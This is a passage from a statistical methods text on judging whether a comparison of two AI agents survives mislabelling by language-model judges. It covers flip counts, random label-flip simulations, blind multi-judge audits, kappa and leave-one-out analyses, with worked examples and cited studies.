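When each task is attempted several times, the McNemar table no longer applies, so the analyst has to count the label changes needed to overturn the result using a confidence interval based on tasks. With $m$ attempts per task, changing one label moves that task's paired difference by $1/m$. The analyst tries each possible change, recalculates the lower end of the interval, keeps the change that lowers it most, and repeats until the interval includes zero. Running a full bootstrap at every step would be slow, so it makes sense to search with the standard-error formula and check the final answer with the bootstrap.

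Suppose A and B each run five times on the 200 tasks, giving 2,000 labels, and every attempt turns out like the first. If the interval is based on tasks, changing 24 labels is enough to lose significance, about the same share of labels as before. Treating the 1,000 pairs of attempts as independent raises that number to 58, which makes the result look more than twice as resistant to wrong labels as it is.

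The smallest set of label changes that overturns the result has 24 changes, all on five tasks. They turn all of B's passes into failures on four tasks that both agents passed, and four of its five passes on another. Overturning the result with changes spread over different tasks would take 27, because large shifts on a few tasks add more to the variation between tasks than small shifts on many. Errors concentrated on a few tasks are also fairly realistic, since a judge that applies the wrong requirements to a task will probably mislabel every attempt at it. The analyst should therefore report the number of tasks affected as well as the number of labels.

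If tasks share a template, the search should use standard errors clustered by template. When the data are complicated, a search that changes one label at a time may miss a smaller set of changes that would also overturn the result. The number it finds is then only an upper bound on the smallest number of wrong labels that would do so.

### What random errors do

Suppose instead that each label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, whichever agent it belongs to and whether it is a pass or a failure. An agent with success rate $p$ then has an expected measured rate of

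$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

The first term is the same for both agents, so it cancels in the subtraction. The expected difference is the original difference multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. It shrinks as errors become more common but keeps its sign until half the labels are flipped.

| Share of labels flipped | B's expected lead | Share of runs in which B stays ahead |
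|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 points | – |
| 5% | 8.1 points | over 99% |
| 10% | 7.2 points | 99% |
| 15% | 6.3 points | 95% |
| 20% | 5.4 points | 90% |

A 10% flip rate changes about 40 labels, more than twice the 19 that could put A ahead. But about 22 of those changes hurt B and about 18 help it, so B's lead falls by fewer than 4 tasks on average. The direction of the result holds up better than its statistical significance. At this rate, the exact p-value stays below 0.05 in only about a third of runs.

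Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, ran a random-flip test on a much larger set of labels. To learn which behaviors in a model's written reasoning go with correct answers, they had GPT-4o read 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models and mark whether each of nine behaviors, such as self-correction or expressing doubt, was present. For each behavior, they calculated the "lift", which is the accuracy of traces with the behavior minus the accuracy of traces without it. They then flipped 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the behavior labels at random and recalculated the lift, using 1,000 trials.

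The ranking of the behaviors mostly stayed the same. For text-only models, confidence calibration (certainty that matches the strength of the reasoning) and alignment with relevant knowledge remained at the top, and acknowledging uncertainty came last in every trial. Only hypothesis testing was unstable, and its original lift was just 1 point.

The published figures are enough to calculate how much each effect should shrink when labels are flipped at random. For confidence calibration in text-only models, the expected lift falls from 79.6 points to about 64 with 10% of labels flipped and about 56 with 15%. Chance moves these estimates by only about a point in either direction, so the lift should stay positive in practically every trial. For hypothesis testing, the expected lift is about 0.7 points with 10% flipped and 0.6 with 15%, and chance should turn it negative in about a fifth and a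 quarter of trials, respectively. Careless, evenly spread labeling mistakes are therefore unlikely to change the ranking, but they can reverse the sign of a near-zero effect.

Random label flips do not reveal judge errors that depend on whether the trace's answer is correct. GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labeled each trace. If that made it more likely to label a correct trace well calibrated, the lift would be too large. Nyandwi and colleagues ran other checks, including a manual review of 120 traces that agreed with GPT-4o on 95% of decisions, but they acknowledge that systematic bias remains possible.

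Another problem with treating the test as a simulation of judge error is that the original labels already contain mistakes, and the analyst adds more. If a judge gets 10% of labels wrong at random and the analyst then flips a random 10% of all the labels, about 18% end up wrong. If the judge's errors for A and B were purely random at 10%, the difference without them would be about 11 points, larger than the 9 observed. A random-flip test therefore shows how a result holds up under extra noise, but not what the result would have been with correct labels.

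### Choosing more realistic error rates

A single flip rate for all labels rarely describes a judge well. In *XL-SafetyBench*, a benchmark of model safety in ten countries, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared their main judge with human annotators on 700 responses to harmful requests and 350 culturally sensitive scenarios, and found agreement of 83% and 88%, respectively. They then ran 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at the observed rates of disagreement. The model rankings were stable, though they note that this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

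A label-flip test may also need different rates for false passes and false failures. *When Privacy Moves ML-Mediated Decisions On Device* (Sarkar, 2026) simulated advertising auctions using 50,808 records labeled by one language model, with no human labels. Only 5,245 records qualified for an advertisement, so flipping 10% of all labels would have added about 4,600 false positives and nearly doubled the qualifying group. Sarkar instead treated 10% of the qualifying records as false positives, turned 1% of the full set into false negatives, and put another 525 records in the wrong category. The main result, that overspending rises as budget information gets older, still held after all 1,558 changes. Sarkar claims only that the result is robust to this construction, "not semantic validity".

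The flip rate also needs care when agents rarely succeed. If both agents fail 95% of their tasks, a 10% flip rate creates about twice as many false passes as there are real ones. Even realistic flip rates for passes and failures don't account for the most damaging possibility, that the judge favors A or B.

Suppose B really succeeded on 99 tasks, and the judge wrongly passed 19 of its 101 failures while labeling A perfectly. The judge would report 118 successes for B and 100 for A, although A really had one more than B. Those errors affect fewer than 5% of the labels. A false-positive rate of 19% is not unusual, and one judge in Li's study had a far higher one, but a rate of 19% for one agent and zero for the other would be unusual. Whether smaller gaps between agents are common is a question about differential error. Random flips almost never put A ahead at realistic rates because nearly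 half of them favor B.

### Whether the count adds anything to the p-value

Critics of the fragility index object that it mostly restates the p-value. Li, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates*, calculated the index for 66 trials with significant results. The median was 3, and in 21 trials changing one patient's outcome was enough to make the result non-significant. The rank correlation between the index and the reported p-value was −0.857, where −1 would mean that a smaller p-value always went with a larger index. The correlation with sample size was weaker, at 0.437.

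Alexander and colleagues, who favor fragility measures, accept the connection between the index and the p-value. If the index is given a plus sign for significant results and a minus sign for the rest, it is positive exactly when the p-value is below the threshold. Requiring the index to exceed a higher number makes the test stricter. For A and B, the 4 comes from the same table as the p-value, and the 18 is the 9-point lead multiplied by 200 tasks.

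The critics are right that there is no new information here. But the flip count does show something about label error that a reader would not get from the p-value alone. Suppose another comparison has 2,000 tasks, of which B alone passes 238 and A alone passes 182. The p-value is about 0.007, almost the same as for A and B. Here is how the two compare:

| | 200 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
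| B's lead | 9.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Exact p-value | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Changes needed to lose significance | 4 of 400 labels (1.0%) | 15 of 4,000 labels (0.4%) |
| Changes needed for a tie | 18 (4.5%) | 56 (1.4%) |

The larger evaluation has the higher flip count, but a much lower error rate could overturn its result. At a fixed p-value, the flip count grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, while the number of wrong labels grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Large benchmarks with small, highly significant differences are therefore especially vulnerable to judge error. The flip count should always appear beside the total number of labels. The "fragility quotient" used in medicine combines the two by dividing the fragility index by the sample size. Its median in the neonatal trials was 0.014.

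There is also no agreed threshold for calling a result fragile. Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024), in *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, complain that reviews in their field reach the same alarming conclusion whether the median fragility index is one patient or seven. They also consider it a mistake to compare the index with the number of patients who dropped out, as many reviews do. In the trial with 40 and 26 recoveries, the index is 4, but adding four missing patients, split evenly between the groups and with the worst possible outcomes, raises the p-value only from 0.006 to 0.023. The result loses significance only when eight are added.

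Their warning applies differently to paired agents. Ties don't count in the McNemar test, so adding a missing task that only A would have passed has the same effect as changing a tied task into a win for A. Four such tasks would raise the p-value for A versus B to 0.054. Whether a missing attempt matters as much as a wrong label therefore depends on the design, so the analyst should calculate the two effects separately.

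### How plausible the worst case is

The flip count assumes that errors fall where they do the most to overturn the result. This can make a result look more fragile than it is, and Alexander and colleagues propose a measure based on more typical cases. Their stochastic fragility index is the smallest $k$ for which more than half of all groups of $k$ people could reverse the result if some members had different outcomes.

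In the smoking study, this raises the count from 6 to 21. The increase is much larger for the 2000 American presidential election. Al Gore would have won if 538 of Florida's nonvoters had voted for him, but Florida's nonvoters made up only 1.8% of registered voters nationwide. A random group of registered voters nationwide would need about 30,000 members to have a better-than-even chance of including 538 Florida nonvoters.

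For A and B, the stochastic index makes little difference. B's 118 passes and A's 100 failures would all hurt B if they were wrong, and together they make up more than half of the 400 labels, whereas Florida's nonvoters were rare. A random group of only 8 labels is therefore more likely than not to contain enough of them for the result to lose significance. The worst case is doubtful because all the errors would have to favor B. The stochastic index does not address this, since it still assumes the most harmful changes within each group.

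In 2021, Baer and colleagues introduced another approach, which allows only changes that meet a minimum probability set by the analyst. For agents, an audit could supply the probabilities. If it showed that the judge almost never fails a successful attempt, the analyst would stop turning A's failures into passes. The flip count would still be 4, because changing four of B's passes to failures is enough to overturn the result.

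The most useful comparison is between the flip count and the errors that an audit finds for each agent. Suppose an audit against reference labels finds that 10% of B's passes and 6% of A's passes are wrong, along with 5% of each agent's failures. That implies about 27 wrong labels, but they raise B's score by about 8 tasks and A's by about 1, so the net error in B's favor is about 7. B would still lead by about 11 tasks, or 5.7 points, but it would be much harder to defend the lead as statistically significant, since 4 to 6 well-placed errors are enough to remove significance. Comparing the flip counts with all 27 errors would have wrongly suggested that A might be ahead.

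The audit has to be large enough to measure the gap between the agents' error rates. With 50 audited passes from each agent, the 4-point gap between 10% and 6% would have a standard error of more than 5 points. For an evaluation of this size, it would be better to check all 218 passes. Checking only the 42 tasks on which the agents got different labels would save money, but it would miss errors on the other 158, where fewer wrong labels would be enough to overturn the result.

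## Blind audits by several judges

The flip count shows how many of the 400 labels would have to be wrong to undo B's lead, but someone has to look at the attempts again to find out whether any labels are wrong. Some evaluators trust a label only after judges who don't know what is being tested have reproduced it.

They argue that the way labels are produced can bias them toward B. The developer who hopes that B is better often writes the judge's prompt too, tries it on a few trajectories and adjusts it until the verdicts look right, which is more likely when they favor B. The trajectory may also name the agent, and a colleague who checks the labels by hand sees each label before the evidence and needs a reason to overrule it. The table of results shows none of this. Judges that aren't told which agent they are grading, which one the developer favors or what the original label was can still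 be wrong, but not for these reasons. The check also takes little compute, since three models can regrade all 400 attempts in 1,200 calls.

Checking labels by hand can change a result a great deal. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether models refuse different requests when a server processes several together. Automatic scoring found changed labels for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary test questions. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and confirmed only 17. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a change of behavior. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

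A single reviewer checked only the suspected changes. This review could remove false alarms but could not find changes the scorer had missed, so it could lower the rate but not raise it. A reviewer who sees only suspected changes also knows what to look for. A fuller audit avoids both problems.

### A protocol for A and B

1. Freeze the labels and the analysis. The developer saves all 400 labels, the code that produces the 9-point lead, and a statement of what result would count against the claim. Nobody corrects an original label after seeing an auditor's verdict.
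2. Sample by agent, condition and original label. A has 100 passes and 100 failures, and B has 118 and 82. The auditor draws at random from each of these four groups and later weights the results by group size. If the agents also ran under different conditions, such as with and without an add-on, each condition needs its own groups.
3. Strip out names, conditions, original labels and hypotheses. Model versions, file paths and run numbers can also identify an agent, so random codes replace them. The prompt asks whether the attempt succeeded and does not mention a comparison.
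4. Randomize the order, so that A's and B's attempts are mixed. If the judges compare two outputs side by side, they see each pair in both orders.
5. Judge every attempt in a fresh context. Each call contains the instructions and one attempt, so that earlier verdicts cannot influence the next one. The judges should come from several developers and, where possible, not from those whose models power A or B.
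6. Fix the rule for ties and disputes beforehand. With three judges, the majority can decide, but the rule also has to cover answers that are uncertain or unreadable. Anyone who settles a dispute works under the same blinding.
7. Rerun the headline analysis on the audited labels. The developer reports the new difference, interval and p-value beside the originals.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) does much of this with a single judge. The study tests whether probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. Schwarz labeled 450 matched pairs of requests by hand and froze the labels, scores and thresholds. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged each of the 900 requests in a fresh context using only a fixed rubric, without seeing the labels, the probes' scores or the results. It agreed with 94.2% of the labels.

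Schwarz had defined two subsets of the data before looking at the verdicts, and then repeated the analysis on each. The consensus subset drops a pair only if the judge directly contradicts one of its labels, which leaves 432 pairs. The strict subset also drops pairs with an uncertain or missing verdict, which leaves 402. On the primary set of pairs, the probes had been 14 to 30 points less likely to score a harmful request above a harmless one than on broader test data. Removing the disputed pairs changed the probes' scores on matched pairs by at most 2.3 points, so the main result held.

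Dropping a disputed pair is a milder test than giving it the judge's label, because a dropped pair can never count against the result. The pairs themselves did worse in the audit. Schwarz had built each pair from requests of similar form, but the judge rated the forms as similar in only 72% of them. Swapping the order of the two requests changed at least one of the judge's answers for 49 of the 450 pairs, which is why step 4 uses both orders.

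The rule for missing verdicts can matter much more than it did there. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked five models whether agents had followed a written safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. With Gemini 3 Flash, the rewording changed 7.6% more verdicts than simply asking again did. But the model also returned many unreadable answers after the rewording, and counting these as changes raises the figure to 26.6%. An evaluator who sees the results before choosing a rule can pick the one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

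### What blinding cannot hide

Judges have to see an agent's work, which often reveals which agent did it. B may be recognizable by its closing summaries, the usual length of its trajectories and the tools it tends to choose. An add-on can be even harder to hide. If B has a memory tool and A does not, every call to that tool identifies B.

Models may also recognize work like their own. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which measures how often judges repeat their verdicts, had GPT-4o-mini compare its own answers with GPT-4o's. The study acknowledges that the judge's apparent preference for whichever answer came first could partly be a preference for its own answers. Hiding which model wrote each answer would not have separated these two explanations.

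An auditor could have another model rewrite every trajectory in a uniform style, but the rewriting might add or remove evidence of success. Deleting the closing message is safer if the result is in a database or a file, but the auditor can't do this when the message is the result. To test either method, the auditor can show each judge a few labeled examples from each agent after its verdict and ask it to guess whether agent 1 or agent 2 produced the attempt. Guesses that are right about half the time suggest that the blinding worked. If 80% are right, the judges can tell the agents apart and may still be biased toward B's style. The auditor needs reference labels for both agents to measure that bias.

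### Why the same judge must answer twice

An auditor needs to rerun the original judge on exactly the same material to separate disagreement from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose that a new judge changes 9% of the labels and the original judge changes 6% of its own labels on the rerun. Only about 3 points are then left to attribute to the new judge or the blinding.

This variation can be large. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each choose between two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 8 of the 29 questions had a rate above 20% for each judge. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, cut the averages to 2.8% and 7.9%, but one question still had a flip rate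 of 50%.

The flip rate in this study is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict. Two single runs disagree more often than that. If 14% of a judge's runs on a question depart from the majority, and there are only two possible verdicts, the chance that two runs differ is

$$2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86 \approx 0.24.$$

So the study's estimate that about one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun is probably too low. On the other hand, the study deliberately paired answers of similar quality and randomly varied their order between runs, so the rates include any effect of order. A judge that passes or fails one trajectory at a time may be more consistent. An auditor therefore needs to know how often verdicts change on a rerun with the judge, material and settings in use.

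Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times at temperature zero and counted how often pairs of runs disagreed. They then reworded the policy by changing its sentence structure, replacing words with equivalents, or moving its exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each new version kept the same meaning in six respects, including scope, exceptions and burden of proof. To measure the effect of rewording, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed without rewording from the share that changed with it.

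| Judge | Changed on an identical rerun | Extra changes after rewording | Changed from a strict to a lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

Between 7% and 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed after each kind of rewording, but nearly all of those changes were ordinary variation, and the remaining 1.1 points were not statistically significant. Without subtracting ordinary variation, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked nearly twice as sensitive to wording as Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect was significant for the other three main judges. Just moving the exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model that Weng and colleagues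 added to see whether scale mattered, showed no extra changes.

Weng and colleagues may subtract slightly too much. They take the majority verdict of the three reruns as the original verdict, but their baseline counts disagreements between pairs of single runs. As with the flip rate, a single run disagrees with the majority less often than with another single run. This could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is below zero.

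Asking a judge many times and taking the majority reduces the random part of its error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. But a stable verdict can still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992. It also had the largest position bias, with the answer shown first winning at a rate 19 points away from an even split.

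### Agreement beyond chance

Auditors usually report the share of labels on which two judges agree. That share is hard to interpret, because judges who mostly give the same verdict will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

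Suppose two judges label 100 attempts and agree on 84. If each passes half of the attempts, they would agree by chance on $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 50\%$, and kappa is $(0.84 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.68$. If each passes 90 attempts, chance agreement rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$, and kappa is only 0.11. A judge that passed every attempt without reading it would then agree with each of the two judges on 90 attempts, more than the 84 on which they agree with each other.

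Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, and found that exact agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.511, but agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time. They conclude that exact agreement greatly overstates how well judges distinguish better answers from worse ones.

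Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.5. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because the first answer can win, lose or tie. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their exact-agreement figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties, and the most likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that their kappa includes them. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is always right, the average gap was only about 10 points, close to what the correction for chance should produce. Anyone who reports both measures should compute them on the same items.

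The same study gives a reason not to choose auditors by their general reputation. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, which records preferences, but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, whose labels record whether an answer is objectively correct. Judging whether an agent completed a task is closer to judging correctness than preference.

Even when kappa is high, relabeling can change the result of the comparison between A and B. Suppose three blind judges regrade all 400 attempts, and their majority keeps 372 of the labels. Agreement is 93% and kappa is 0.86, which most researchers would consider excellent. Across the 28 changed labels, B loses 12 passes and gains 4, which leaves it with 110, while A loses 7 and gains 5, which leaves it with 98. B's lead shrinks from 18 tasks to 12, or 6 percentage points. If B alone passes 27 tasks and A alone passes 15, the exact p-value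 is 0.088 and the interval for B's lead runs from −0.3 to 12.3 points.

If the 28 changes had affected the two agents equally, the lead would still be 9 points, with the same agreement and almost the same kappa. Agreement and kappa measure how many labels changed, but not which agent the changes favor, so the protocol ends by rerunning the headline analysis.

### When blind judges repeat the same mistake

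Blinding prevents errors caused by information judges shouldn't have, such as the agent's name, but it doesn't prevent misunderstandings they share. If the task description leaves out a requirement, three judges may all pass attempts that ignore it.

Ding and Wu (2026) encountered this problem in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, their audit of a security benchmark. In each CyberGym task, an agent must write an input that triggers a known software defect. Ding and Wu checked whether the description, patch and program versions supplied with each of the 1,507 tasks all concerned the same defect. A DeepSeek model labeled every task twice, without seeing its first answer the second time, and gave the same label both times for 1,400 tasks. Experts settled the other 107 and rejected both of the model's labels in four of them.

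Two runs of one model with one prompt can make the same mistake, so Ding and Wu had human reviewers check a sample of 90 of the 1,400 matching labels, two per task, without seeing the labels or the model's reasoning. Their review left 88 labels unchanged. For one of the two labels that changed, both runs had reported an unrepaired defect because the patch was incomplete, but the fixed version of the program already contained a later repair.

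When a reviewer disagreed with the original label, Ding and Wu re-examined the task and confirmed the final decision themselves. They did not re-examine labels that the reviewers accepted, so any error shared by the model and the reviewers would have stayed in the data. Using more judges from different developers lowers this risk, but their errors can also be correlated, so three matching verdicts may be weaker evidence than if the judges erred independently.

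In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, Li (2026) compared LAYA and JEV, two small models that make quick decisions for agents, such as which tool to call. Another DeepSeek model, acting as judge, relabeled 360 of the cases without seeing the dataset's labels or either model's answers. Where LAYA and JEV disagreed, the judge sided with one of them in 145 cases, and in 131 of those it chose JEV's answer. Li does not count this as independent confirmation that JEV is better, because the judge and JEV may share systematic preferences.

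Requiring blind judges to reproduce a label is a reasonable minimum, and any failure to reproduce it needs an explanation. But a label they do reproduce may still be wrong, so their agreement is not enough to establish that it is correct. For some tasks, running a test or checking a database would show whether the label is correct without more votes from judges.

### How much a small audit can rule out

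An audit that finds no errors does not show that there are none. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the chance of drawing $n$ correct ones in a row is $(1-e)^n$. The highest error rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad e \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ding and Wu apply the statistical rule of three to the largest group in their audit, the tasks where the model had found no inconsistency. Their reviewers checked 40 of these and found no errors, so the error rate could still be as high as $3/40$, or 7.5%. In a group of 1,134 tasks, that would mean up to about 85 wrong labels.

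Both errors the reviewers found were among 25 tasks from another group of 149. At that rate, the group would contain about 12 wrong labels, or 0.85% of the 1,400. Dividing 2 errors by 90 checks gives 2.2%, which is too high because Ding and Wu deliberately sampled that group more heavily. The 0.85% is only a best estimate, and they do not treat it as an upper limit.

For A and B, suppose that an auditor checks 50 of B's 118 passes and finds them all correct. The rule of three still allows an error rate of 6%, or about 7 false passes. An exact calculation, which accounts for the large share of passes already checked, lowers the limit to 5. But 4 false passes are enough to remove significance if they fall on tasks that A also passed. To rule out 4, the auditor would have to check at least 62 of the 118 and find no errors. When a result has a low flip count, a small audit can reveal errors but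 can rarely show that the result holds up.

The composition of the sample matters as much as its size. In Li's audit, the judge agreed with the dataset's labels on 90.0% of the items that both LAYA and JEV answered correctly, 75.7% of the items where they disagreed, and only 12.7% of the items both got wrong. An overall agreement rate would therefore depend mainly on the mix of these items in the sample. The 12.7% rate could mean that many of the dataset's labels are wrong, or that the judge makes the same mistakes as the two models.

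### Instructions move labels as much as judges do

Some of those disagreements may also have arisen because the judge and one dataset's labels used partly different criteria. When Li told the judge to read the questions leniently instead of strictly, 32 of 114 labels (28%) changed. All 114 came from the items that LAYA and JEV had both got wrong. Li attributes most of the changes to that dataset, which counts a passage as relevant to a question even if the passage doesn't answer it.

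*The Coin Flip Judge?* tests the effects of changing the judge and changing the prompt. The two judges preferred different answers on 7 of the 29 questions (24%). Two versions of the prompt that were meant to be equivalent led to different preferences in 5 of 20 cases (25%). These samples are small, but the effect of changing the prompt was not negligible compared with that of changing the judge.

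Deliberately changing the standard has a still larger effect. Weng and colleagues' judges disagreed with one another on 12% to 37% of identical items. Switching from a strict to a lenient version of the same safety policy changed 32% to 71% of a judge's verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. A judge that follows its instructions should change its verdicts when the policy changes, so a blind audit tests the combination of a judge and an instruction.

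The wording of the judges' instruction could decide whether A or B is ahead if the agents succeed in different ways. Suppose B often completes the customer's request but also changes a setting nobody asked it to change. Judges would fail those attempts under a strict instruction and pass them under a lenient one. Adding more blind judges with the same instruction would only make the result more precise for one reading of the task.

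The auditor should therefore use the original instruction first, because otherwise a changed label could reflect either a judge's error or a new standard. In a second round, the same judges can apply another reasonable reading of the instruction, written before anyone sees the first round's results. If B leads in both rounds, its lead doesn't depend on which of the two readings is used. If B leads only under the more lenient reading, the developer has to say which kind of success the customers need, because adding judges can't settle that question.

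## Removing one domain, one model or one judge at a time

Even if blind judges confirmed all 400 labels, most of B's lead could still come from 50 of the 200 tasks. Some evaluators therefore give little weight to a narrow interval until they know that the result doesn't depend on any one domain, model or judge.

An average depends on the mix of tasks. The evaluation's designers chose to test A and B on 50 tasks in each of four domains, and few customers will have that mix of work. The task-cluster bootstrap keeps roughly the same mix in every redraw, so its interval does not reflect that choice. Adding tasks in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around an average that may describe none of the domains. If B's true lead is 28 points in one domain and between 2 and 4 points in the other three, customers with work in the first domain would gain far more than the published 9 points,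 and everyone else would gain far less.

Results can also be lopsided for ordinary reasons. B may have a tool that helps with only one kind of request, or its training data may have included tasks from one domain. Checking for a lopsided result requires no new runs or labels.

### What to delete and what to report

Before seeing the results, the analyst should list the domains, models or judges that the leave-one-out analysis will remove. After each removal, the analyst should repeat every step of the calculation, including any rule for selecting tasks or models. The report should give the estimate and its interval after each removal, the largest change from the full estimate, and whether the stated conclusion still holds.

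Suppose B's lead of 18 tasks consists of net wins of 14, 2, 1 and 1 in the four domains. Removing each domain in turn gives these results:

| Domain removed | Only B passes | Only A passes | B's lead | 95% interval | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 12 | 9.0 points | 2.8 to 15.2 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 2.7 points | −3.7 to 9.1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 10.7 points | 3.2 to 18.1 | 0.009 |
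| 3 | 25 | 8 | 11.3 points | 4.0 to 18.6 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 26 | 9 | 11.3 points | 3.8 to 18.8 | 0.006 |

The largest change is 6.3 points, from removing domain 1. B still scored higher after every deletion, but the conclusion that its lead is statistically significant does not hold in every case, nor does the conclusion that B is at least 5 points better.

For a plain average over tasks, a short formula shows why domain 1 matters so much. If part $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ tasks and its own difference is $\hat\theta_g$, removing it changes the overall difference $\hat\theta$ to

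$$\hat\theta_{(-g)} = \hat\theta - \frac{n_g}{n-n_g}\,(\hat\theta_g - \hat\theta).$$

B leads by 28 points in domain 1, which is 19 above the average, so removing that domain lowers B's estimated lead by $19 \times 50/150 = 6.3$ points. A part can therefore be influential because its result is unusual or because it is large. Removing a domain with half the tasks moves the estimate three times as far as removing one with a quarter of the tasks, if both results are equally far from the average.

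Losing significance is a weaker warning than a large change in the estimate, because every deletion also discards data. With four equally sized domains, removing one widens the interval by about 15%, even if the lead is the same in every domain. A result with such an even lead and a p-value between about 0.024 and 0.05 would lose significance after any deletion. B's result is strong enough that, if its lead had been even, removing a domain would have left a lead of 9 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 16.2. The loss of significance without domain 1 therefore comes mainly from the smaller lead.

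### When two models carry an average gain

The same check applies when a developer tests an add-on with several models and reports the average gain. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested whether written plans help agents with simulated retail customer service. Each agent received either a plan written for its task or an equal number of words from the store's policy in random order. This control separates the effect of the plan's content from the effect of having more text.

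Zhang and colleagues paired the runs by model, task and repetition, which gave 265 pairs from four models and 23 tasks. The plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points. The 90% interval, from a bootstrap over whole tasks, ran from 1.15 to 13.36. They then removed each model in turn:

| Model removed | Its own gain | Gain without it | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 13.43 points | 5.05 points | −2.02 to 11.79 |
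| Qwen Turbo | 13.33 points | 5.37 points | −1.49 to 12.56 |
| Doubao Pro | 4.35 points | 8.16 points | 1.58 to 15.15 |
| Kimi 32k | −1.45 points | 10.20 points | 4.02 to 16.67 |

All four estimates are positive, but two of the intervals include zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the direction is stable across these deletions but the strength of the evidence depends on which models are included, which seems right. The choice of a 90% interval also matters. They don't report a 95% interval for the average gain, but a normal approximation gives about −0.1 to 14.4 points. By the standard applied to A and B, the result would narrowly miss significance even with every model included.

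The benchmark's own checks decided whether each run succeeded, so none of this uncertainty comes from a language-model judge. An evaluation with judged outcomes would depend on the choice of models in the same way, and it could also have label errors.

Removing one model at a time can also understate the problem. The published figures imply that the plans produced 19 more successes than the shuffled text. DeepSeek contributed 9 of these, Qwen 8 and Doubao 3, while Kimi had one fewer success with the plans. Removing only DeepSeek leaves a net gain of 10 successes, and removing only Qwen leaves 11. Removing both leaves a net gain of 2 successes in 138 pairs, or 1.4 percentage points. With four models, there are only six ways to remove two, so an analyst can easily try them all.

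Even the gains for DeepSeek and Qwen are uncertain individually, with p-values of 0.32 and 0.086 after a correction for testing five models. Zhang and colleagues left the fifth model, MiniMax, out of the average because it never succeeded without added text, and they required a baseline success rate of at least 5%. The plans did not help MiniMax, and including its 27 pairs would lower the average gain to about 6.5 points. Readers need to know about such exclusions because they also remove data, before the leave-one-out analysis begins.

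### Removing judges

Removing one judge from a panel can accidentally change the standard for success. If a majority of three judges decides each label, removing one leaves two, who may disagree. Counting disagreements as failures would make success harder. The analyst can avoid this by scoring each attempt by the share of judges that passed it, both before and after the removal.

Suppose three judges grade A and B, and separately put B ahead by 20, 9 and 7 tasks. The average lead is 12 tasks, or 6 points. Removing the judge that favors B most lowers the lead to 4 points, while removing either of the others raises it to about 7. B stays ahead whichever judge is removed, but a developer who needs a lead of at least 5 points would have to look closely at the judge that reported 20.

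Wang and colleagues removed judges on a larger scale in MobileJudgeBench, their benchmark for judges of phone agents. It has 931 human-labeled trajectories from 289 tasks. They created 30 judge variants by combining five language models with six judging methods, which differ in how they present a trajectory and structure the prompt. Among other questions, they asked whether judges that label individual trajectories well also rank agents well.

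They measured labeling quality with the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of successful attempts that the judge passes. Across the 30 variants, the rank correlation between F1 and agreement with the human ranking of agents was 0.90. A bootstrap over tasks, with the judges held fixed, gave a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.92.

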